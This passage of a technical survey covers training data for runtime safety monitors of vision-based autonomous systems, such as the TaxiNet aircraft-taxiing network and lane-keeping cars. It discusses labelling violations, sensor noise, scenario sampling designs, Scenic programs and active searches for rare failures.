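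While a run is still going on, a monitor often can't tell whether a requirement for the whole run will be satisfied or violated. For example, an aircraft that has kept to the line so far may still leave it. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give this as a reason for predictive monitors, which reach a verdict sooner by forecasting the rest of the run.

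### Violations already under way

At seconds 5 and 6 in the table the label is +1, but the aircraft has already crossed the limit, so a warning would come too late to prevent the violation. This matters a great deal for the taxiing data, where the aircraft often followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. Suppose it crosses the limit at second 50 and stays outside until the run ends at second 200. With a three-second horizon, 151 windows get the label +1, but only three come before the crossing. A monitor could get the other 148 right by checking whether the last known metric was positive, which would inflate its test scores.

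Developers can distinguish new violations from ongoing ones by checking the metric at time t. If it is negative and the label is +1, a new violation is about to start. If it is already zero or more, they can drop the window or score it separately. *RTAMT* (2020), a tool for computing robustness, has a "rise" operator that formally expresses an onset as a condition that was false at the previous step and is true now. An aircraft that wobbles between 4.9 m and 5.1 m would produce a new onset every few seconds, so developers may also want to require a few safe seconds before counting another.

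For robot arms, people have to decide when a failure starts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives a rule that a program can apply. The onset is the earlier of two moments: when the hand last lost its grip on the object, and when 90% of the successful attempts had already got further than the failed one ever does. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, had a Gemini model find the onset in videos instead, at about one cent per failed run. They then compared four ways of labelling failed runs:

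- every time step as a failure
- every step from shortly before the onset to the end
- only the steps shortly before the onset, leaving out everything after it
- every step up to the onset, leaving out everything after it

They left out the later steps in the last two cases because those steps show a run that has already failed, so labelling them safe would have been contradictory. An alarm counted as early only if it came at or before the onset. The last kind of label gave the best early detection on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark.

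The winning label also marks the calm opening of a failed run as a failure, which Ma and colleagues objected to. But they wanted to detect whether the robot is failing now, while Podolinsky and colleagues wanted to predict whether it will fail. For prediction, an early moment is a fair example if something in it already points to the coming failure. A fixed horizon of a few seconds is a compromise, because it excludes moments so early that they probably contain no such sign.

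### When the metric comes from a sensor

X-Plane provides the aircraft's exact position. In operation, the actual distance, as Sharifi and colleagues define it, depends on the GPS positions of the aircraft and the centreline, and GPS has errors. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) follows an international standard that splits a sensor's error into a constant offset, which is unknown but the same in every reading, and a random error that changes from reading to reading. A radar that measures the distance to the car ahead has both kinds of error.

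If the offset is at most 1 m and the random error at most 0.5 m, a reading of 4.2 m means that the true distance is between 2.7 m and 5.7 m and the metric is between −2.3 and +0.7. This reading alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the aircraft is inside the limit. In their warehouse robot example, Finkbeiner and colleagues handle this uncertainty by raising an alarm only when more than 65% of the possible range lies outside the safe area.

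Checking each reading separately can miss violations. Suppose a sensor has a constant offset of at most 1 m and a random error of at most 0.1 m, and it places the aircraft 5.4 m to the right at one moment and 5.3 m to the left at another. The aircraft was within the 5 m limit at the first moment only if the offset is at least 0.3 m to the right, and at the second only if it is at least 0.2 m to the left. Both can't be true, so the aircraft must have crossed the limit at least once. Finkbeiner and colleagues show the same effect with their robot, where the step-by-step check passes a run that an analysis of the complete record proves to be a violation. Developers who label real runs afterwards have the complete record, so they can use the stricter method.

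Random error also distorts window labels, because each label depends on the largest value in the window. Suppose an aircraft rolls steadily at 4.8 m and each reading has an error spread evenly between −0.5 m and +0.5 m. Each reading then has a 30% chance of showing 5 m or more, and the chance that at least one of three readings does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. About two thirds of the windows would be labelled +1 although the aircraft never left the safe area, and a longer horizon would increase that share.

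The robustness score gives the size of error that a verdict can withstand. At second 1 in the table, the score for the next three seconds is 0.2 m, so errors below 0.2 m cannot change the label. Larger errors might change it. For more complex requirements, the min and max rules can underestimate the tolerance, as *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) points out, so a cautious monitor will sometimes find a case inconclusive when the readings do settle it. Another approach is to put the uncertainty into the requirement itself. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes logics that can do this, for example by requiring the aircraft to be within 5 m with a probability of at least 99%.

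### Time-to-collision

Developers of driving systems often measure danger by time-to-collision. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the time until the vehicle breaks its safety requirement if it continues at its current velocity. It is therefore a forecast, and can be wrong even when the sensors are perfect. At second 3 in the table, the aircraft is 4.5 m from the line and has moved 0.2 m outwards in the last second. At that speed it would reach the 5 m limit in (5 − 4.5) / 0.2 = 2.5 seconds, but it gets there after about 1.5 seconds because its drift speeds up.

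Henzinger and colleagues compared time-to-collision with a method that also accounts for changes in velocity. They used a simulated 1/10-scale racing car that had to keep at least 0.5 m from the edge of the track, and forecast half a second ahead. With controllers that follow a planned path, time-to-collision missed the danger at 11,232 of about 2.6 million time steps and raised false alarms at 100,915. The other method had 269 misses and 33,049 false alarms. With controllers that steer towards the widest gap, which drive less smoothly, time-to-collision raised fewer false alarms (12,371 against 36,329) but had more misses (19,011 against 711).

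A monitor trained on labels such as "time-to-collision below two seconds" learns to reproduce a straight-line forecast, including its errors on bends. Developers with a simulator do not need such labels, because they can look up what happened next in the recorded run. Time-to-collision may still be useful as an input to the monitor.

### A limit in the wrong place

A wrong limit makes every label near it wrong. In more than 4,000 random runs by the Berkeley team, TaxiNet failed the 1.5 m requirement 44.8% of the time, even with a 10-second grace period at the start, but the aircraft left the runway in only 9.1%. A monitor for the tighter limit would interrupt many runs in which the aircraft was in no danger of leaving the runway. If the limit is too loose, warnings may come too late. Sharifi and colleagues also set a 5 m limit for the car, but a car at that limit is less than 0.5 m from the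 edge of the track, so a warning has to come well before the limit to be useful.

A requirement can have a reasonable threshold and still fail to allow for correct behaviour. For example, if an aircraft starts 4.5 m from the centreline and parallel to it, the steering rule given earlier turns it more than 5° towards the line, even with perfect estimates. The 5° heading limit would label this correct recovery a violation. A better requirement would be "within 5° of the line's direction, or moving towards the line", which signal temporal logic can express with an "or".

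Developers who stored the true distance can correct a limit without rerunning the simulator. To change the limit from 5 to 1.5, for example, they subtract 1.5 from each stored distance and recompute the labels. If they stored only yes-or-no labels, they have to repeat the simulations.

### What only the simulator knows

Many signals in a simulated history are unavailable, or less precise, once the system is in operation.

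| Signal | In the simulator | On a real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The network's estimates | Exact | Exact |
| Distance from the centreline and heading | Exact | Measured, with errors |
| Period of the day | Set by the developer | Known from a clock |
| Cloud cover | Set by the developer | Roughly known from a weather report |
| Error in the network's estimate | Exact, by subtraction | Only as good as the independent measurement |
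| Distance over the next few seconds | In the record after the run | Unknown |

Developers can use all of these signals to compute labels, because the deployed monitor does not need labels. But not all of them are suitable as inputs to the monitor, because a monitor that learns to rely on an exact signal in training will receive a poorer version of it, or nothing, in operation.

The past values of the safety metric are the difficult inputs in Sharifi and colleagues' formula, because the deployed monitor needs a measured distance from the centreline every second. If that measurement were always accurate, the aircraft could steer by it and would hardly need the camera network. The monitor is therefore most useful where the measurement is good enough to reveal danger but too coarse or unreliable to steer by. Its inputs there will contain errors that X-Plane's exact values lack. Developers can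 prepare the monitor for these errors by computing the labels from the exact distances and adding realistic sensor errors to the distances that the monitor reads.

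## Choosing scenario parameters to cover the conditions of operation

Training histories contain only the conditions that developers set up in the simulator. To choose those conditions, developers turn the operational design domain into a list of scenario parameters, each with a range of values.

Standards help in listing the parameters. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), for automated road vehicles, specifies a hierarchy of operating conditions with static and dynamic attributes. ASAM OpenODD, a standard from an industry association, has three main categories, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025): scenery such as road types, environment such as weather and lighting, and dynamic objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues,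 2023) includes the easily overlooked system health parameters, which state whether the system must keep working with, for example, a failed sensor.

The Berkeley team that tested Boeing's taxiing network varied six parameters, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* lists with their ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
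| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None, or 25% to 100% |
| Starting distance from the centreline | Up to 8 m on either side |
| Starting point along the runway | Up to 2,000 m from its beginning |
| Starting heading | Up to 30° off the runway's direction |

The team set the last three ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within the 10 seconds the requirement allowed, and would stay on the runway if it tracked the line properly. An aircraft that started much farther out would break the requirement however well the network performed, so its label would be useless for learning about the network. Rain has a lower limit because the simulator, X-Plane, seemed to draw rain only from about 25% upwards.

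A list of separate ranges is still incomplete, since some values cannot occur together. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. They consider it almost impossible to define such relationships in advance for processes as complex as weather. Instead, they start from recorded operating data and count a new condition as inside the design domain if it is similar enough to the recorded ones. A new system may not have such data yet.

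Engineers call a scenario logical if it gives a range for each parameter, and concrete if it gives each parameter a single value. For example, "flying at night in the rain" is a logical scenario, and a flight at 10 pm with 40% rain is one concrete version of it. A simulator can only run concrete scenarios.

### Fixed and changing parameters

A static parameter keeps its value for a whole run. All four taxiing parameters in the study by Sharifi and colleagues, including cloud cover and starting distance, are static. A dynamic parameter, such as the position of another vehicle or the weather on a long drive, changes during the run.

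Unlike a static parameter, which is a single number, a dynamic parameter needs a rule for how it changes. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) sets such rules for a self-driving car in CARLA. Rain and cloud each range from 0 to 100 but can change by at most 5 points between scenes, so going from no rain to the heaviest rain takes at least 20 steps. Traffic density can change by at most 10 on a scale of 20, and also depends on the type of road. Without these limits, a random sampler could switch from sunshine to a downpour between two scenes, and a monitor might learn to react to sudden changes that don't happen in real weather.

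### Four ways to pick the runs

Once the ranges are fixed, developers have to decide which points in them to simulate. Much of the advice on this comes from people who tune the settings of machine learning models, who also have to spread a few computationally intensive trials over many ranges.

To use a **grid**, developers divide each parameter's range into equal parts and run every combination. With four runs and two parameters, say time of day from 6 am to 6 pm and cloud cover from 0 to 100%, the runs are at 9 am and 3 pm, each with 25% and 75% cloud. Running every combination guarantees full coverage if the space is discrete and reasonably small, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review. A grid also works for continuous parameters such as these two once developers have divided each range into levels.

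In random sampling, the developer draws each value independently. The method is simple, but runs can cluster. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) shows an example in which nine random points in a square leave one quadrant empty. Nine random points miss at least one quadrant about 29% of the time.

A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that keeps filling the largest gaps. To get the first parameter's value for a run, the developer writes the run's number in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after a binary point. If the first parameter is time of day, runs 1 to 4 land at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 of the range, which are noon, 9 am, 3 pm and 7:30 am. The second parameter, cloud cover, uses base 3, which gives 33%, 67%, 11% and 44%. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for testing driving systems, uses Halton sequences because they leave smaller gaps than the same number of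 random runs.

**Latin hypercube.** The developer divides each range into as many equal strips as there are runs and uses every strip exactly once. For four runs, the strips are three hours wide for time and 25 points wide for cloud cover. The developer shuffles the cloud strips, pairs them with the time strips, and draws a random value inside each strip. One possible result is:

| Run | Time strip | Cloud strip | Values drawn |
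|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 am to 9 am | 50% to 75% | 7:40 am, 62% |
| 2 | 9 am to noon | 0% to 25% | 10:15 am, 11% |
| 3 | Noon to 3 pm | 75% to 100% | 2:05 pm, 88% |
| 4 | 3 pm to 6 pm | 25% to 50% | 4:30 pm, 40% |

These four runs include four different times and four different amounts of cloud, while the grid has only two of each. If only the time of day affects the network, half of the grid's runs repeat a time already tested.

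In a small design, the shuffle can make the sky steadily clear or cloud over during the day. This happens in two of the 24 possible orders, and the developer then cannot tell whether the time of day or the clouds caused a failure. Latin hypercubes are also hard to extend, because a fifth run needs strips of a different width. With random or Halton sampling, the developer can add more points.

The four runs also cover only four of the 16 combinations of strips. Each combination has a one in four chance of being in the design, so five independent designs, or 20 runs, cover an expected 1 − (3/4)⁵ of the combinations, about 76%. A 16-run grid would cover them all. Donovan, Burrage and colleagues (2015), in *Estimates of the coverage of parameter space*, proved that orthogonal sampling, a stricter relative of the Latin hypercube, has the same expected coverage. Both designs spread the runs well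 along each parameter, but neither guarantees any particular combination.

For discrete parameters, developers can get partial coverage from a covering array, a list of runs in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) applied covering arrays to settings such as fog and the colours of a pedestrian's clothes. The covering arrays also found more cases where the car only just hit or missed something than purely random tests did.

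The choice of sampling design can matter for training as well as testing. The Berkeley team retrained Boeing's taxiing network on two equally large sets of images, one drawn at random and one with a Halton sequence. The two networks met the tracking requirement about equally often (82% and 83% of runs), but the aircraft left the runway in 3.9% of runs with the network trained on random samples and 0.6% with the one trained on Halton samples. Nobody has shown the same gain for a monitor.

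### What 1,996 runs can cover

Sharifi and colleagues used a Latin hypercube for their taxiing data because each run in X-Plane takes a long time. A grid with ten levels for each of the four parameters would need 10,000 runs of 200 seconds each, or about 23 days of simulated time. Their 1,996 runs add up to about 4.6 days. A grid with no more than 1,996 runs could have only six levels per parameter, since seven would need 7⁴ = 2,401.

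Even so, 1,996 runs can miss a failure entirely. Suppose the network fails only when each of the four parameters falls within a certain 18% of its range. For the time of day, that would be a window of more than two hours, but the four windows together cover only 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%, of the parameter space. With independent sampling, the chance that every run misses this region is 0.999¹⁹⁹⁶, or about 14%. It takes about 4,600 runs to bring that down to 1%.

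A Latin hypercube hardly improves these odds, because it spreads the runs along each parameter separately and the failure depends on all four at once. It helps a great deal if the failure depends on only one parameter, such as the time of day. If the failure occurs only in a window covering 0.1% of a 12-hour day, that window lasts 43 seconds. With 1,996 runs, the hypercube places one run in each strip of about 22 seconds, so at least one run would almost certainly fall in the window.

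Training also requires finding the region more than once. The expected number of hits is two, and a monitor can learn little from two failures. Samplers that use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones can collect more failures.

A large data set may cover very little of its design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the coverage of 1.97 million recorded rows from VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The paper divides the difference in altitude into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, giving 192,000 combinations. The rows fell into 6,455 of these (3.36%), an average of about 300 rows per covered combination. The data came from earlier projects that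 had not aimed for coverage. The paper's software lists the empty combinations so that developers can simulate them next. One row is enough to cover a combination, so even full coverage would give little information about how the system behaves in each one.

### The two data sets of the forecasting study

| | Taxiing aircraft | Lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,996 | 31 laps, cut into 175 episodes |
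| Average length | About 200 s | 17.5 s per episode |
| Total time | About 111 hours | About 51 minutes |
| How the conditions were chosen | Latin hypercube over four parameters | One lap for each weather setting |
| Share with violations in the part kept for testing | 52% for distance, 21.9% for heading | 33.7% |

The driving set is less than 1% of the size of the taxiing set. Its 31 laps are one in clear weather and ten each in fog, rain and snow, with the intensity rising in steps of 10%. Only one weather parameter varies at a time, so no lap has both fog and rain, for example. Every lap is on the same track. The 175 episodes come from only 31 weather settings, about six per setting, so they are much less varied than 175 separately chosen scenarios would be.

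Sharifi and colleagues read the third driving parameter, the car's starting distance from the centre of the lane, from the record at the start of each episode instead of setting it in advance, so it depends on how the car had been driving. Large starting distances probably occur mostly in weather that the network handles badly, which makes it hard for a monitor to learn the effects of distance and weather separately. The taxiing set does not have this problem because the Latin hypercube shuffles starting distance and cloud cover independently.

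Both sets contain many violations without any special search for them, partly because the networks fail so often.

### Writing scenarios in Scenic

Sampling each parameter separately stops working when scenes contain many objects. If a program placed 12 cars at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for describing plausible scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the moving objects do afterwards. The Berkeley team wrote its taxiing scenarios in Scenic.

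The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places a car 20 to 40 m ahead of the tested vehicle and up to 10 m to either side. The car faces along the road unless the developer specifies otherwise. By default, Scenic requires objects to lie inside the simulated area, not overlap and be visible from the tested vehicle.

Developers can add their own constraints. A hard constraint, written `require`, must always hold, while a soft constraint such as `require[0.5]` must hold with at least the stated probability, here 50%. Scenic meets hard constraints by rejection sampling, which draws random scenes until one satisfies them all. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) describes other tools that use a solver to calculate suitable values instead.

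Rejection changes the distribution in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a developer wants rain in a third of the runs, chooses among six cloud types with equal probability, and allows rain with only two of them. Of every nine draws, on average, six are dry, one is rainy with an allowed cloud type, and two are rainy with a disallowed type, so Scenic discards them. It therefore rains in one run out of seven, or 14%, instead of 33%. The Berkeley team avoided this by first deciding whether it rained, with a one-third probability of rain, and then choosing only among the cloud types that fit.

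Scenic controls moving objects with behaviours, small programs that choose an action at every time step. In one example, a car waits until the tested vehicle is within 15 m and then drives off. A behaviour can also include random choices, such as how hard a car brakes. Developers can restrict whole runs with `require always` and `require eventually`, and Scenic discards any simulation that breaks the rule.

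These rules need care when the runs are meant for training a monitor. A developer who required the aircraft to always stay on the runway, just to keep the runs tidy, would discard the worst failures. Discarding a simulation also wastes the computing time used to run it, whereas Scenic rejects unsuitable starting scenes before the simulator starts.

Scenic works with several simulators, including CARLA and MetaDrive, according to *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars. OpenSCENARIO, the main industry format for scenarios, originally described only concrete scenarios. According to *VAST* (2026), which uses Scenic to test driving software, OpenSCENARIO 2.0 added constraints, but Scenic remains better suited to sampling from probability distributions.

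### Parameters left out or held still

If developers leave a parameter out, the simulator usually gives it the same value in every run. In the Berkeley team's results, TaxiNet performed similarly along most of the runway but steered the aircraft completely off it between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. If every 30-second run had started at the beginning of the runway, the simulations would have missed this failure because the aircraft would never have reached the crossing.

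The network also did poorly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although the images were bright. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the picture in the afternoon and fades under clouds. When they repeated the test with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the problem disappeared. Finding this failure required varying both the time of day and the cloud cover. At 8 am the network did much worse under heavy cloud than under a clear sky, while at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky, so averaging over the whole day would partly hide both effects.

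Leaving out a parameter can be reasonable if developers test it first. The Berkeley team originally varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, found that the mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, and removed it.

Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that seem to lie inside the design domain only because its description lacks a parameter. Such data are especially awkward for a monitor because its inputs also lack that parameter, so a new condition can look just like a familiar one. A parameter range that is too narrow causes similar trouble. In their example, engineers design a component for take-offs at up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed, so the range would have to extend to, say, Mach 0.5.

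Holding a dynamic parameter constant can also make a dangerous condition look harmless. In Stefani and colleagues' data, the other aircraft always flies level. This simplifies the analysis and lets them exclude encounters in which the two aircraft cannot get within 100 feet of each other's altitude in time. The tested aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so it can close about 690 feet in 13 seconds, and an aircraft 1,000 feet above it is excluded. If the other aircraft could descend at the same rate, the gap would close in less than 10 seconds. Stefani and colleagues note that the limit must then use both aircraft's speeds. A monitor trained only on encounters in which the other aircraft flies level would have no examples of this one.

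Fixed weather is probably a smaller problem for a 200-second taxi run, since clouds seldom change much in that time. But a cloud can uncover the sun within seconds and bring back the shadow that caused TaxiNet's errors. Sharifi and colleagues' monitor receives one cloud value for the whole run, which would then be out of date.

### Uniform coverage and real operation

A Latin hypercube with equal strips gives every part of each range the same weight, but in real operation some conditions are more common than others. The Berkeley team placed the aircraft anywhere up to 8 m from the centreline with equal probability, so 81% of its runs started more than 1.5 m away. Pilots would normally begin much closer to the line. The team's 44.8% failure rate therefore applies to its Scenic program, and the rate at an airport would differ even if X-Plane simulated the world perfectly. *ScenicProver* (Vin,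 Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same limitation explicit. Its software calculates a lower bound on the probability that a system meets a requirement, and the bound holds for the distribution that the developer wrote.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy, using the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions.

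The same correction works for simulated runs if developers have stored the scenario parameters. If clear afternoons make up 10% of the simulated runs but 30% of real taxiing, each of those runs should count three times. The accuracy of the weights depends on how well developers know the real conditions, and weighting can't make up for a condition that has no runs. Wiesbrock proposes writing the frequencies into the description of the design domain from the start. Developers would specify how common each value is and how the parameters depend on each other, and an algorithm would calculate the probabilities of the combinations.

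Training runs that cover the operating conditions uniformly have an advantage over runs that follow realistic frequencies, because a monitor also needs examples from unusual conditions. Realistic frequencies matter much more when measuring performance, since they affect how many of the monitor's warnings are correct. Developers can therefore train on runs with uniform coverage and test on a separate set drawn with realistic frequencies.

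## Searching for rare failures and setting their share of the data

Grids, random draws and Latin hypercubes set every scenario before the first run starts. Even if the first hundred runs show that the system fails when the sun is low, the remaining runs stay the same. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) calls such samplers passive. An active sampler uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario.

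Passive sampling finds failures only as often as they occur in the scenario space. If one taxiing run in 1,000 ends in a violation, a developer who wants 500 violations needs about 500,000 runs of 200 seconds each, or more than three years of simulated time. Parallel simulation shortens the wait. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and Verifai* (2021), Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues ran five copies of CARLA at once and simulated 2.7 to 5 times as many scenarios in the same time. But the total computing stays roughly the same, so developers also need runs that are more likely to fail.

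### Guided Bayesian Optimization

Ramakrishna and colleagues built two active samplers for a self-driving car in CARLA. A neural network drives the car, and a radar-based emergency brake can override it. The samplers choose the rain, clouds, time of day, traffic density and road segment, and whether the camera image is blurred or partly covered.

After each simulated scene, a program computes a risk score with two parts. The first adds 0.7 for running a stop sign, 0.8 for running a red light and 1 for leaving the planned route. The second is an estimated collision rate, which depends on factors such as camera faults, unusual images, rain and the type of road. A scene counts as high-risk if its score is above 0.65, a level that 5% of an earlier set of scenes exceeded.

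Their sampler called Guided Bayesian Optimization works like this:

1. It draws a number of random scenes, simulates them and records their risk scores.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to these results. This statistical model gives a predicted score μ for any untested scene, along with an uncertainty σ that is larger far from the tested scenes.
3. It limits the next scene to small changes, such as at most 5 points more or less rain.
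4. Within those limits, it picks the scene with the highest value of μ + √β · σ.
5. It simulates that scene, adds the result to the data, refits the model and goes back to step 3.

The number β controls how much the sampler explores. The sampler adds √β times the uncertainty to each scene's predicted score and picks the scene with the highest total. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.9 for scene A, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a score of 0.5 for scene B, with an uncertainty of 0.2. With β = 1, A gets 0.95 and B gets 0.7, so the sampler picks A. With β = 30, the value Ramakrishna and colleagues used, A gets about 1.17 and B about 1.60, so the sampler picks B because its predicted score is more uncertain.

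Their other sampler, Random Neighborhood Search, is simpler. It draws random scenes until one is high-risk, samples close to that scene until it has six similar ones, then starts again from a random place. It doesn't model the whole space, so it can miss risky regions.

To compare the samplers, the team ran each one for 250 scenes, starting from a dry, cloudless noon with no traffic. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

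| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Time for 250 scenes | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 min | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 min | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 min | 34 |
| Random Neighborhood Search | 83% | 332 min | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian Optimization | 92% | 897 min | 15 |

Guided Bayesian Optimization found the highest share of high-risk scenes but the fewest per hour. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of scenes. The sampler also had a head start because it began with the results of the random search.

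Whether the extra calculation is worthwhile depends on how long each simulation takes. In this experiment, a scene took about 1.3 minutes with random sampling, and the Bayesian sampler added about 2.3 minutes. If each simulation took an hour, the extra minutes would hardly matter and the higher share of failures would justify them.

The experiment provides less evidence about rare failures. Random sampling already produced high-risk scenes two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect sampler could produce them only 1.5 times as often. When failures are rare, the first random scenes may contain none, and the search then depends on a score that rises gradually as the system gets closer to failing.

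### Cross-entropy sampling

VerifAI, the toolkit that the Berkeley team used to test TaxiNet, includes another active sampler, based on cross-entropy. It splits the range of each scenario parameter into equal buckets and learns a probability for each bucket. It looks for the distribution with the lowest cross-entropy relative to the failures found so far, which makes each bucket's probability equal to its share of those failures.

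Suppose a developer runs 20 taxiing scenarios, five in each three-hour bucket from 6 am to 6 pm. One run fails between 9 am and noon, and four fail between noon and 3 pm. The new sampling probabilities would be 0%, 20%, 80% and 0%. Adopting them immediately would be rash, because the sampler would never try the first and last buckets again after only five runs in each. Averaging the old and new probabilities gives 12.5%, 22.5%, 52.5% and 12.5%, so the sampler chooses noon to 3 pm most often but still tries the other times.

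The sampler can use the robustness score as feedback, so it learns from close calls as well as from violations. Dreossi and colleagues used this feedback to test a simulated car that has to steer around a broken-down car behind traffic cones. The active samplers could change the objects' positions and directions, the broken-down car's colour, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. The search revealed that the neural network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, and the tested car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

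One weakness of the cross-entropy sampler is that it learns the probabilities for each parameter separately. TaxiNet did worse under heavy cloud at 8 am but worse under a clear sky at 2 pm. The sampler would learn to favour both times and both kinds of sky, so about half its runs would use the two harmless combinations.

Another weakness is that the sampler can settle on one kind of failure and keep repeating it. Viswanadha and colleagues replaced it with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm named after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. For each bucket it computes

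Q = m + √((2/T) · ln t)

where m is the share of runs in that bucket that failed, T is the number of runs in the bucket and t is the number of runs overall. It samples the bucket with the highest Q. After 100 runs, a bucket with 40 runs and a 50% failure rate has a Q of about 0.98. A bucket with only four runs and no failures has a Q of about 1.52, so the sampler goes there next.

In seven traffic scenarios with a time limit of 30 minutes each, the bandit found slightly fewer failures than the cross-entropy sampler, but the failures it found were more varied. That is probably better for training a monitor, since many examples of the same failure add little.

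### Searching for the hazard boundary

A monitor has to distinguish runs that are about to fail from runs that will only come close, so the most informative runs lie near the hazard boundary, which separates safe scenarios from unsafe ones. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a method that searches for this boundary directly.

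The boundary between safe and unsafe regions is fuzzy because pedestrians in CARLA move randomly and a neural network can produce very different outputs for two similar camera images. Even a mostly safe region therefore contains some failures, so the team calls a region unsafe if its share of failing runs exceeds a threshold that an expert sets, such as 5%. To estimate how close a candidate is to the boundary, MLCSHE compares the failure rate of nearby simulated runs with the threshold.

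Estimating the failure rate around a scenario takes many runs. If 2 of 40 nearby runs fail, the estimate is 5%, but MLCSHE's 95% confidence interval is 1.4% to 16.5%. The method takes that uncertainty into account.

Because the effect of a component's error depends on the situation, the search has to cover scenarios and component behaviours together. MLCSHE keeps separate populations of scenarios and component outputs. It pairs members of the two, simulates the pairs, and recombines and mutates the ones nearest the boundary. The algorithm generates the outputs instead of taking them from a real network. For an object detector, it chooses the positions of detected objects at the start and end of a stretch of time and fills in a straight path between them. In early trials it chose every position freely, and the objects jumped around at random.

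The team tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, in the CARLA simulator. For reasonable definitions of "close to the boundary", MLCSHE found significantly more distinct boundary regions, and found them faster, than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm with the same simulation budget.

Because MLCSHE invents the network's outputs, its boundary map covers any network that does the same job, whereas a map made for one particular network becomes invalid when developers retrain it. However, some of the invented behaviour would never come from a real network. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues consider this harmless because those cases would never arise in operation. That is right for a boundary map, but in a training set such runs still take up simulation time and influence what the monitor learns.

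Sharifi's doctoral thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024), presents MLCSHE and the taxiing monitor as separate contributions. The monitor learned from the Latin hypercube runs described earlier, so the thesis does not show how much training on boundary runs would improve a monitor.

### Starting from near misses

A newer approach searches runs that ended safely for moments when they nearly failed. Foresee, the tool presented in Naziri and Stocco's *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), forecasts the paths of the tested car and of nearby vehicles and pedestrians in a recorded run, then ranks the moments at which they came closest to colliding. It reruns a few seconds around each of these moments with small changes, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

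Naziri and Stocco tested it on two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser. They started from 103 routes that InterFuser had completed without an infraction and 111 that Transfuser had. With four moments per route and clips of 10 seconds, the reruns produced the following numbers of collisions, averaged over three repetitions:

| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
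| At random | 33 | 21 |
| By SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images | 65 | 23 |
| By Foresee | 94 | 28 |

Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice overall, but nearly all of that gain came from InterFuser. With Transfuser, the difference from random choice was very small by the usual statistical measure. The researchers also tried every second of every InterFuser route, which took about 43 days of computing and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found about 40% as many in a small fraction of the computing time.

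Developers who want training data from these clips would have to start them earlier, because a 10-second clip is too short for even one of the taxiing monitor's 12-second training pairs.

Foresee's forecaster also does much the same job as a safety monitor, so an early version of the monitor might be used to find near misses for training the next version. But a monitor that can't detect some kind of danger would never select those moments, so the next version could have the same gap.

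### Why rare failures teach a monitor to stay silent

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show what goes wrong when developers train a monitor on their collected runs to make as few errors as possible.

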